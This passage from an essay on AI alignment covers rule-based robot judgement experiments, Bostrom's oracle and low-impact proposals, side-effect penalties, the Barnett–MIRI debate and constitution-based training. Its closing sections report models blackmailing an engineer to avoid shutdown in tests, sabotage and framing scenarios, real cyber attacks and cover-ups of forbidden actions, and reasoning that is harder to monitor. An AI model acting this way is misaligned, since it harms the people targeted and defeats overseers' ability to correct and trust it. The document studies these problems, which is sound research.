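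In the main experiment, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, judged whether each instruction violated a set of rules, and the researchers compared its answers with the human labels. They then repeated the test after telling the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still follow the rules strictly. Any accuracy that remained would have to come mainly from the rules.

| Rules | Length in characters | Agreement with people | Agreement after the swap |
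|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| A short appeal to what a good person would do, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 rules generated from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

Without rules, the model was tested on a vaguer question, whether an instruction was undesirable, so the first row isn't strictly comparable with the others. Even so, the model scored well without any rules, and the Three Laws added only 1.5 percentage points. On the hospital questions alone, they lowered its score from 89.7 to 87.6 per cent. Rules, especially long and specific ones, made much more difference after the swap. A model can apply a specific test, such as whether a robot has left a fenced area, without any concept of what is good.

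A model produced the amendments by looking for situations where a rule gave a bad result. For example, a robot that applied the First Law strictly might refuse to perform life-saving surgery, so the amended law requires it to minimise harm. Ten rounds of amendment improved several of the machine-written sets of rules but lowered the Three Laws' score from 85.1 to 81.5 per cent.

The model could still misapply specific rules. In a live demonstration, it objected to cutting a banana because of a rule about fragile objects. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that a model needs common sense to interpret any set of rules.

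The method relies on that common sense, so it isn't hand-coding. The same is true of the written constitutions that companies use to train language models. Asimov's 370 characters contain no definition of "harm" or "human being". The model learned what those words mean from its training data, so the designers never had to write the long chain of definitions that Bostrom thought they would fail to complete.

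### Domesticity and the oracle

Domesticity, which Bostrom discusses on pages 140 to 141, is the idea that a machine with a small enough job might not need rules for every situation. To specify how a superintelligence should behave in general, programmers would have to settle every trade-off in every possible situation. Bostrom thinks it might be feasible to specify how it should behave in one particular situation, and to give it a goal that confines it to acting "on a small scale, within a narrow context" (quoted in Danaher).

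Bostrom's example is an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. He warns against simply telling it to give the most accurate answers possible, because it might seize enormous resources to work on a hard question, or arrange for people to ask it easy ones. He suggests the goal of answering correctly while affecting the world as little as possible, except through people hearing accurate and non-manipulative answers. Programmers would then have to define "effect on the world" rather than happiness or justice, and Danaher points out that the AI's standard for a small effect would have to match ours.

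### How a modest goal can use up the world

A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 14* was surprised that Bostrom considered domesticity easier, because chapter 8 of the book had already explained how modest goals can lead to infrastructure profusion. Suppose an AI's goal is that exactly ten paperclips exist, with a utility of 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. It makes ten, counts them and is 99.9999 per cent sure that it has succeeded, so its expected utility is 0.999999 if it stops there. Turning a mountain range into cameras and computers to check the count might raise that to 0.9999999. Mountains have no value under this goal, so the AI starts converting them. It can never be completely certain, because its senses or memory might be faulty, so it always has a reason to build more.

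Bostrom also considers an AI that accepts any plan with, for example, a 95 per cent chance of success. It might make ten paperclips and stop, but the plan that consumes the mountain range passes the same test, and nothing in the goal favours the plan that uses fewer resources. *Superintelligence 12*, from the same reading group, mentions short time horizons as another possible remedy. An AI that cares only about the next hour gains nothing from a factory that takes a year to build, though it could still do a lot of damage in that hour with existing equipment.

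One commenter there proposed the goal "Make 10 paperclips and then do nothing", without killing people or disturbing the world. He argued that we would have no reason to expect an AI to understand the first half of this instruction if it could not understand the second. This is a fair point about a machine that learns its concepts from people, but the second half is much harder to code by hand. A programmer could specify Petersen's prototype paperclip exactly, while there is no similar specification for leaving the world undisturbed.

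Chapter 8 also describes a hypothetical AI whose final goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. The AI turns the solar system into computers, including the atoms in people's bodies. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says the idea may have come from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

In November 2026, AI helped prove the hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge found the proof while working with Anthropic's model Claude. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets computers check proofs.

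Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis tells us very little about Bostrom's example, because nobody had written the hypothesis into Claude as its only final goal and Claude had no means of rebuilding planets. Alpöge guided it through months of repeated attempts, according to a *Quanta* article that Torres (2026) summarises in *No. 035*. In *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, Snider (2026) is encouraged that Claude kept working on the problem and apparently did not hack into a university to look for someone else's solution. This is some evidence about how a trained model behaves, but not about how a maximiser with a hand-written goal would behave.

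The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers ran the proof through several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof. The volunteers then declared full confidence and stopped, as people who also care about other things would. An agent that cared only about having the right answer would have had a reason to build another checker.

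### Putting a price on side effects

A penalty for side effects would give such an agent a reason to stop. Its general form is:

total = task reward − λ × d(world, baseline)

The baseline is the state the AI should stay close to, d measures how far the world has moved from it, and λ is the penalty per unit of distance. The penalty can be small if the task reward has a ceiling. Suppose that digging up the mountain range counts as a distance of 1 and λ is 0.001. The paperclip AI would lose 0.001 by digging and gain only 0.0000009, so it leaves the mountains alone.

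The difficulty is defining the baseline and the distance. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of this research, calls formalising low impact "elusive".

A small example shows how much depends on the baseline. A robot earns 10 points for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt that would otherwise carry it over an edge and break it. In the same room, a cook is about to eat a sandwich. The robot loses 4 points if the vase ends up different from the baseline, another 4 if the sandwich does, and 1 point for the effort of any action beyond lifting the vase.

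| What the robot does | Baseline: the room at the start | Baseline: the room if the robot had never acted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −8 | 0 |
| Saves the vase | 6 | 6 |
| Saves the vase and takes the sandwich away | 9 | 1 |
| Saves the vase, then puts it back on the belt | 1 | 9 |

If the baseline is the room's starting state, with the vase whole and the sandwich uneaten, the robot confiscates the cook's lunch to keep the room as it was. The baseline can instead be what would have happened if the robot had never acted. In that case the vase would have broken, so the robot collects its reward for saving the vase and then lets it break.

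A stepwise baseline avoids both results by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. The robot loses 4 points for lifting the vase, because the vase would otherwise have broken. After that, doing nothing would keep the vase safe, so the robot would lose another 4 points, and spend effort, by putting it back on the belt. It would also lose 5 points for taking the sandwich. The robot therefore saves the vase and lets the cook eat.

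Victoria Krakovna and colleagues use this baseline in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), but they note that an agent is not penalized for damage that doing nothing would also have caused. A driverless car that does nothing at high speed may leave the road and hit someone, so it would receive no penalty for steering into the same person. For a car, "following the road" would be a better baseline, but the paper acknowledges that it is hard to define one that suits every task.

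### Three measures of distance

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, contains one of the early proposals for measuring distance. It compares the world in which the AI is switched on with the world in which it isn't. One version uses a huge list of measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalises the AI if switching it on would noticeably change the measurements we should expect. The hope is that no AI could take over the world without changing some of them.

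Penalising large impacts would also penalise effects that people want. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an asteroid heading for Earth and a laser that could destroy it if somebody knew where to aim. A low-impact AI would not supply the coordinates, because saving the Earth is a large impact. They suggest asking one AI for the horizontal coordinate and another for the vertical one, with each AI assuming that nobody will receive the other's answer. Either coordinate is useless alone, so each AI expects its answer to have little effect.

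Krakovna and colleagues measure what the agent can no longer bring about:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b, s) − R(x, s), 0)

Here x is the current state, b is the baseline state, and the sum runs over every state s in the set S of possible states. R measures how easily the agent could reach s from x or b. If the robot moves a chair, the penalty is small because it can move the chair back, but if it breaks a vase, the penalty is larger because it can never reach any state in which the vase is intact.

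The program calculates reachability between all pairs of states. This is practical in a small simulated world, but the real world has far too many states. The formula also treats all states as equally important, although people care much more about being able to reach some than others. The paper suggests giving each state a weight, but choosing the weights would mean specifying a good deal of what people value.

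Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed in 2019, asks instead how an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. Apart from a scaling factor, the agent's reward for taking action a in state s is:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R is the task reward and ∅ means doing nothing. Each Qᵢ is the score the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took the action and then pursued that goal as well as it could. The vertical bars mean that the agent is penalized for gaining ability as well as for losing it. This penalty is a promising answer to infrastructure profusion, because an AI that took over a mountain range full of computers would become better at almost any goal and would be penalized for the improvement. The auxiliary goals don't have to describe human values. In a 2020 follow-up, Turner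 and colleagues reduced side effects in a more complex simulated world using a single randomly generated auxiliary goal.

Armstrong later found a loophole. The agent could build a second machine to carry out its task and restrict the agent, so that the agent's own ability to achieve the auxiliary goals stayed about the same. The formula doesn't limit what the second machine can do.

These formulas are short, but a programmer could not simply type one into a machine that acts in the open world. Someone would have to choose the baseline and λ, and the machine would need a model of the world detailed enough to predict the measurements, identify the states or estimate each Qᵢ. It would almost certainly have to learn that model. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) combines a version of attainable utility preservation with four other utility functions, which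 cover matters such as truthfulness and deference to people. It proves limits on how often an agent would violate them, and these limits allow for errors in the utility functions because Nayebi expects machines to learn those functions.

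## Whether language models have changed the problem

Language models have strengthened Ernest Davis's objection that if an AI understands human morality, programmers could simply tell it to follow that morality. These models can discuss right and wrong in ordinary English, although nobody programmed them with a definition of either.

### Telling a machine to follow the morality it understands

Davis (2014) suggests a possible wording for the instruction in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*. The programmers choose some admirable people who are already dead, so that the AI cannot manipulate their preferences, and tell it: "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." The AI would learn what they disapproved of from their biographies. Davis means this as a minimum standard that would stop the AI from killing or enslaving everyone, not as a guide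 to everyday decisions. He would feel safer with a superintelligence guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that worked out a better morality for itself and might decide that a worthier species should replace us.

MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, published a few months later, repeats Soares's point that understanding a morality does not mean adopting it. It also considers when the programmers would give the instruction. Suppose they want the AI to do what Gandhi would have wanted. If they write this before the AI is intelligent, they have to define "Gandhi" and "preference" in code. If they wait and ask an intelligent AI for the definitions, they need some reason to believe its answers. MIRI also does not expect an AI's ethics to improve automatically along with abilities such as vision. People can easily check whether a program is getting better at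 visual puzzles, but they disagree about ethics, and an AI with bad ethics may be just as powerful.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could answer questions about what Gandhi would have disapproved of, and its developers could still retrain it, so it fit neither half of this dilemma.

### Barnett's argument

In October 2023 Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI, argued that models like GPT-4 should have made MIRI's researchers more optimistic. His subject was the value identification problem, the problem of producing a usable function that tells valuable outcomes from worthless ones. He reasoned as follows:

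1. MIRI's researchers had treated value identification as hard, or at least as far from trivial. Soares had written that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".
2. Their examples called for ordinary human judgement. The man outside the burning building needed a device that shared his own judgements, not those of an ideal moral philosopher.
3. GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an ordinary person, and anyone could read its answers.
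4. Later models would do this better, and for more than text, so people would soon be able to use one as an adequate "human value function".

He concluded that value identification was easier than MIRI had suggested, and that alignment, the wider task of getting AI to pursue what people intend, was probably easier too.

Barnett claimed that GPT-4 had gone far towards telling people honestly which of two outcomes they would prefer. This is different from understanding what people value or being motivated to act on it. A con artist may understand exactly what his victim treasures, but the victim can't rely on him for an honest answer about it, and an honest adviser may tell you which outcome you would prefer but do nothing to bring it about. Barnett agreed that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand people at least as well as a con artist does, and he explicitly did not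 claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

GPT-4 still fell short of the function MIRI had in mind. Arbital describes the ideal as a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns the universe's value. GPT-4 judged verbal descriptions, which someone has to write. If an AI describes its own plan, it can leave out whatever would lower the plan's score.

### Prediction, preference and the telephone

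Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human values, a point he repeated in 2024. He thinks the complexity of these values matters because all of it has to end up in the AI's preferences.

Barnett answered that he had never accused MIRI of expecting an ignorant superintelligence. He argued that a reliable scoring function would make the required goal much simpler. The AI would only need the goal of getting a high score from that function, instead of having every human value built into its motives.

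The argument resumed in 2024 under Yudkowsky's note on the Outcome Pump essay. He objected that nobody can connect a function directly to an AI, because the function has to exist somewhere as a physical thing. If it is a person pressing a button, an AI trying to get the button pressed may drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. Barnett was more hopeful that supervisors could stay in control. He said that checking an answer tends to be easier than producing one, and that people can check with the help of other programs that have no goals of their own.

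Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, questioned the value of the function itself. He argued that a program that asks GPT-4 what is good may be very short, but so is a program that phones a random number and asks whoever answers. He asked why consulting GPT-4 would solve the alignment problem if phoning a friend doesn't. Other commenters pointed out that the friend would be slow, would know little about the decision and could not be consulted about every step. Bensinger himself had mentioned one possible advantage of a model, its ability to produce enormous numbers of new moral judgements without anyone hiring thousands of people. Developers now use models this way to train other models.

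Soares thought human-level judgement was the wrong standard. He argued that ordinary people cannot directly name something safe for a superintelligence to optimise, so a machine that matches them cannot either. He allowed that careful people might do so indirectly, by specifying a process for working out what is worth wanting. Pointing the AI at GPT's model of a human instead would probably give much worse results, because small errors in how that model reflects on its values could grow into large differences in its conclusions.

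He also predicted that if developers trained one of the next models only on data from before 1991 and asked it what superintelligent machines should do, it would not invent anything like coherent extrapolated volition. He admitted that this would be only a loose test of the ability he had in mind.

Barnett thought this set a higher standard than before. Soares had illustrated the problem with Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which is told to fill a cauldron and floods the room. Knowing when to stop filling a cauldron takes no superhuman moral insight. Yudkowsky had also written that he was worried about AI killing everyone, not about its failure to match human values exactly. Another commenter replied that ordinary decency might not be enough for a ruler with unlimited power, since someone can be a good neighbour without being a good judge or general.

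Barnett is right that MIRI treated specification as a real problem. In a 2017 talk, Soares said that the design of a process for learning values and the machinery that maximises the result were both critical. But Bensinger recalled that by 2014 MIRI was using "value specification" to mean the part of the problem that would remain once people could make an AI reliably maximise diamonds, and that it considered this part "smallish but nontrivial". He conceded that MIRI's use of the term had been needlessly confusing. If his recollection is accurate, even a complete solution to value specification would have removed only a modest part of MIRI's pessimism.

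### A short pointer to something complicated

The technical question underneath this is how much information a goal needs when the machine already has human concepts. Let K(V) be the Kolmogorov complexity of a description of values V, and K(V | M) the length of the shortest program that produces V when it can also use a model M. The two are related by

K(V) ≤ K(M) + K(V | M) + a small overhead

because one way to produce V is to build M first and then use it. If M already exists, only K(V | M) remains to be supplied, and this can be tiny even when K(V) is enormous. The text of *Hamlet* runs to about 30,000 words, but one word is enough to tell the owner of a complete Shakespeare which play you mean.

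Bensinger noted that GPT-4's grasp of human values does not show that they are simple, because GPT-4 learns many complicated things. On this measure, though, the values can be complicated as long as they are easy to pick out from everything else in M.

A short pointer helps only if training installs the right one. One participant in the debate suggested asking which of the goals that would do well in training is simplest, given the model's knowledge and the biases of the training process. "Do what is good for people" and "do what the people rating you will approve of" would earn similar ratings most of the time. Suppose that the first takes 40 bits to specify and the second 30, and that each additional bit halves the chance that training settles on a goal. The second goal, which is the wrong one, is then 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as likely as the first. These figures are hypothetical, and nobody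 knows how to measure the real ones, but they show that the length of the right pointer matters less than whether its rivals are shorter.

Some versions of the pessimistic argument treat an AI's goal almost as a random draw that is very unlikely to produce complicated values. A commenter in the 2024 thread objected that a random draw would almost never produce even a simple goal chosen in advance. A 100-bit goal would come up about once in 10³⁰ draws. Engineers routinely train machines to compute very complicated functions, so the difficulty is more likely to be making such a function the machine's goal.

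The function must also stay accurate under strong optimisation. Suppose a language model judges plans correctly except for one in a million, a terrible plan that it gives the highest possible score. An AI that draws up 100 plans at random and carries out the one the model scores highest has about a 0.01 per cent chance of choosing a terrible plan. If it draws up ten million, the chance is 99.995 per cent, although the model is just as accurate. An AI trained to raise its score could find the mistakes faster, because it is rewarded for each one it finds. A model that seems reliable in conversation may therefore be unsafe as the target of a powerful search, unless people find and correct its mistakes first.

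None of this strengthens the case for hand-coding values. Barnett thinks AI must learn human values because they are too complex for anyone to write the utility function from scratch. Yudkowsky says that precise physical conditions will not capture what people want, and Barnett does not dispute this. Bensinger has criticised an old essay of his own for seeming to assume that programmers could give an AI a finished utility function.

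### What Bostrom expected

The same disagreement came up again in late 2025, this time over how to read *Superintelligence*. The essayist JDP had written that, contrary to Bostrom, AIs would probably understand what we mean by our goals before they became superintelligent. As evidence, JDP quoted Bostrom's discussion of an AI that makes people happy by replaying a minute of bliss. Oliver Habryka objected that Bostrom says the opposite in that passage, which includes the sentence "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant."

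JDP replied that the important moment is when the programmers write the goal. Bostrom expects them to get it wrong by default. If an earlier, controllable AI had contained a good representation of happiness, the programmers would have used it. So Bostrom must have expected no such representation until the AI was superintelligent or had become impossible to correct. JDP restated the claim more clearly, saying that developers can now have "high quality, nuanced representations of concepts like 'happiness'" when they begin training an AI to pursue a goal.

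Another commenter pointed out that Bostrom called the difficulty the value-loading problem, not the value-understanding problem. Bostrom may have expected weaker AIs to have the right concepts in a form that programmers couldn't extract or use as a goal. Contradicting him would require showing both that AIs acquire the concepts early and that training can then make them care about the right things.

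Habryka is right about the quoted sentence. JDP's revised claim has better support in chapter 12. Bostrom's timing dilemma there depends on a primitive AI lacking human concepts and an advanced one already having a goal to protect. But the dilemma does not require that an AI gain those concepts only when it becomes superintelligent, and JDP conceded that Bostrom might have seen using an existing representation as a further, less central difficulty. JDP did not think alignment would happen by itself, and expected naive reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher scores, to "definitely get bad results" if a language model supplied the scores. In JDP's view, the problem had gone from one that nobody could solve even in principle to one that was "merely tricky".

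### How a constitution enters a model

Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude is an English document about how Claude should act and why. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes several ways of training a model on it. In one, a language model writes documents that discuss the constitution and stories about AIs that follow it. The researchers train Claude to predict this text, much as it learned to predict its earlier training text. They then train it on example conversations, and finally by reinforcement learning.

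Each stage changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The constitution does not assign a number to each possible outcome, and the finished model does not run it as a program or look up its clauses before acting. Anyone can calculate how changing the penalty in a hand-written utility function will change the scores, but to learn the effect of changing a sentence in the constitution, Anthropic has to train a model again and test it.

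The researchers tested the methods on a known fault. In fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In one scenario, the AI's goal is to serve American interests. It learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to decommission it, and finds out from emails that he is having an affair. In others, the AI is tempted to sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over the three kinds of scenario, after further training on different conversations. A token is a word or part of a word.

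| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more discussion of ethics and values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| An AI advises people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

A language-model judge had checked that the AI resisted temptation in every example behind the 15 per cent figure, yet those examples helped only a little. The result was even worse when Kutasov and colleagues selected examples with the model that normally scored Claude's answers during training. They suspect that this scoring model, like Claude, was poor at judging how an AI should behave in such situations. This is a practical problem for Barnett's proposal, because a judge built much like the model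 it judges may make the same mistakes. Training a model to produce whatever the judge scores most highly would also test the judge more severely than selecting examples does.

The advice conversations worked well with far less text, even though in them the person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it using the relevant section of the constitution. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent. Being able to ask a model for moral judgements on a large scale was therefore useful, which Bensinger had doubted. However, the judgements improved the training examples and did not become a function for Claude to maximise.

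Training on documents and stories also helped, cutting the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent in one experiment, although the stories were not about blackmail. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of training on documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

### How far trained values carry over

These tests cover only a small sample of the situations an AI might meet. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing after Anthropic trained it on imitations of the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the broader training. Even Opus 4.5, which never misbehaved in the blackmail tests or related ones, gave different answers when researchers asked what it believed than when they asked what Claude believed. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had not fully adopted Claude's character.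 They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, and they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations.

Success with current models may therefore be weak evidence about more powerful ones. evhub (2025) calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which was first written for colleagues at Anthropic. evhub would probably choose the coherent extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus over that of a typical human, but remains very worried about future models.

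Later evidence from the same company is less encouraging. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other systems have carried out cyber attacks on real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey adds that researchers increasingly need to study a model's internals to anticipate how training will affect its alignment.

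Newer models may also be harder to check by reading what they write. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Barnett's case for using a model as a value function relied on people being able to inspect its judgements. People can still read such a model's answers, but they will find it harder to tell how it reached them, so Lindsey's team is working on ways to examine the model's internal activity directly.
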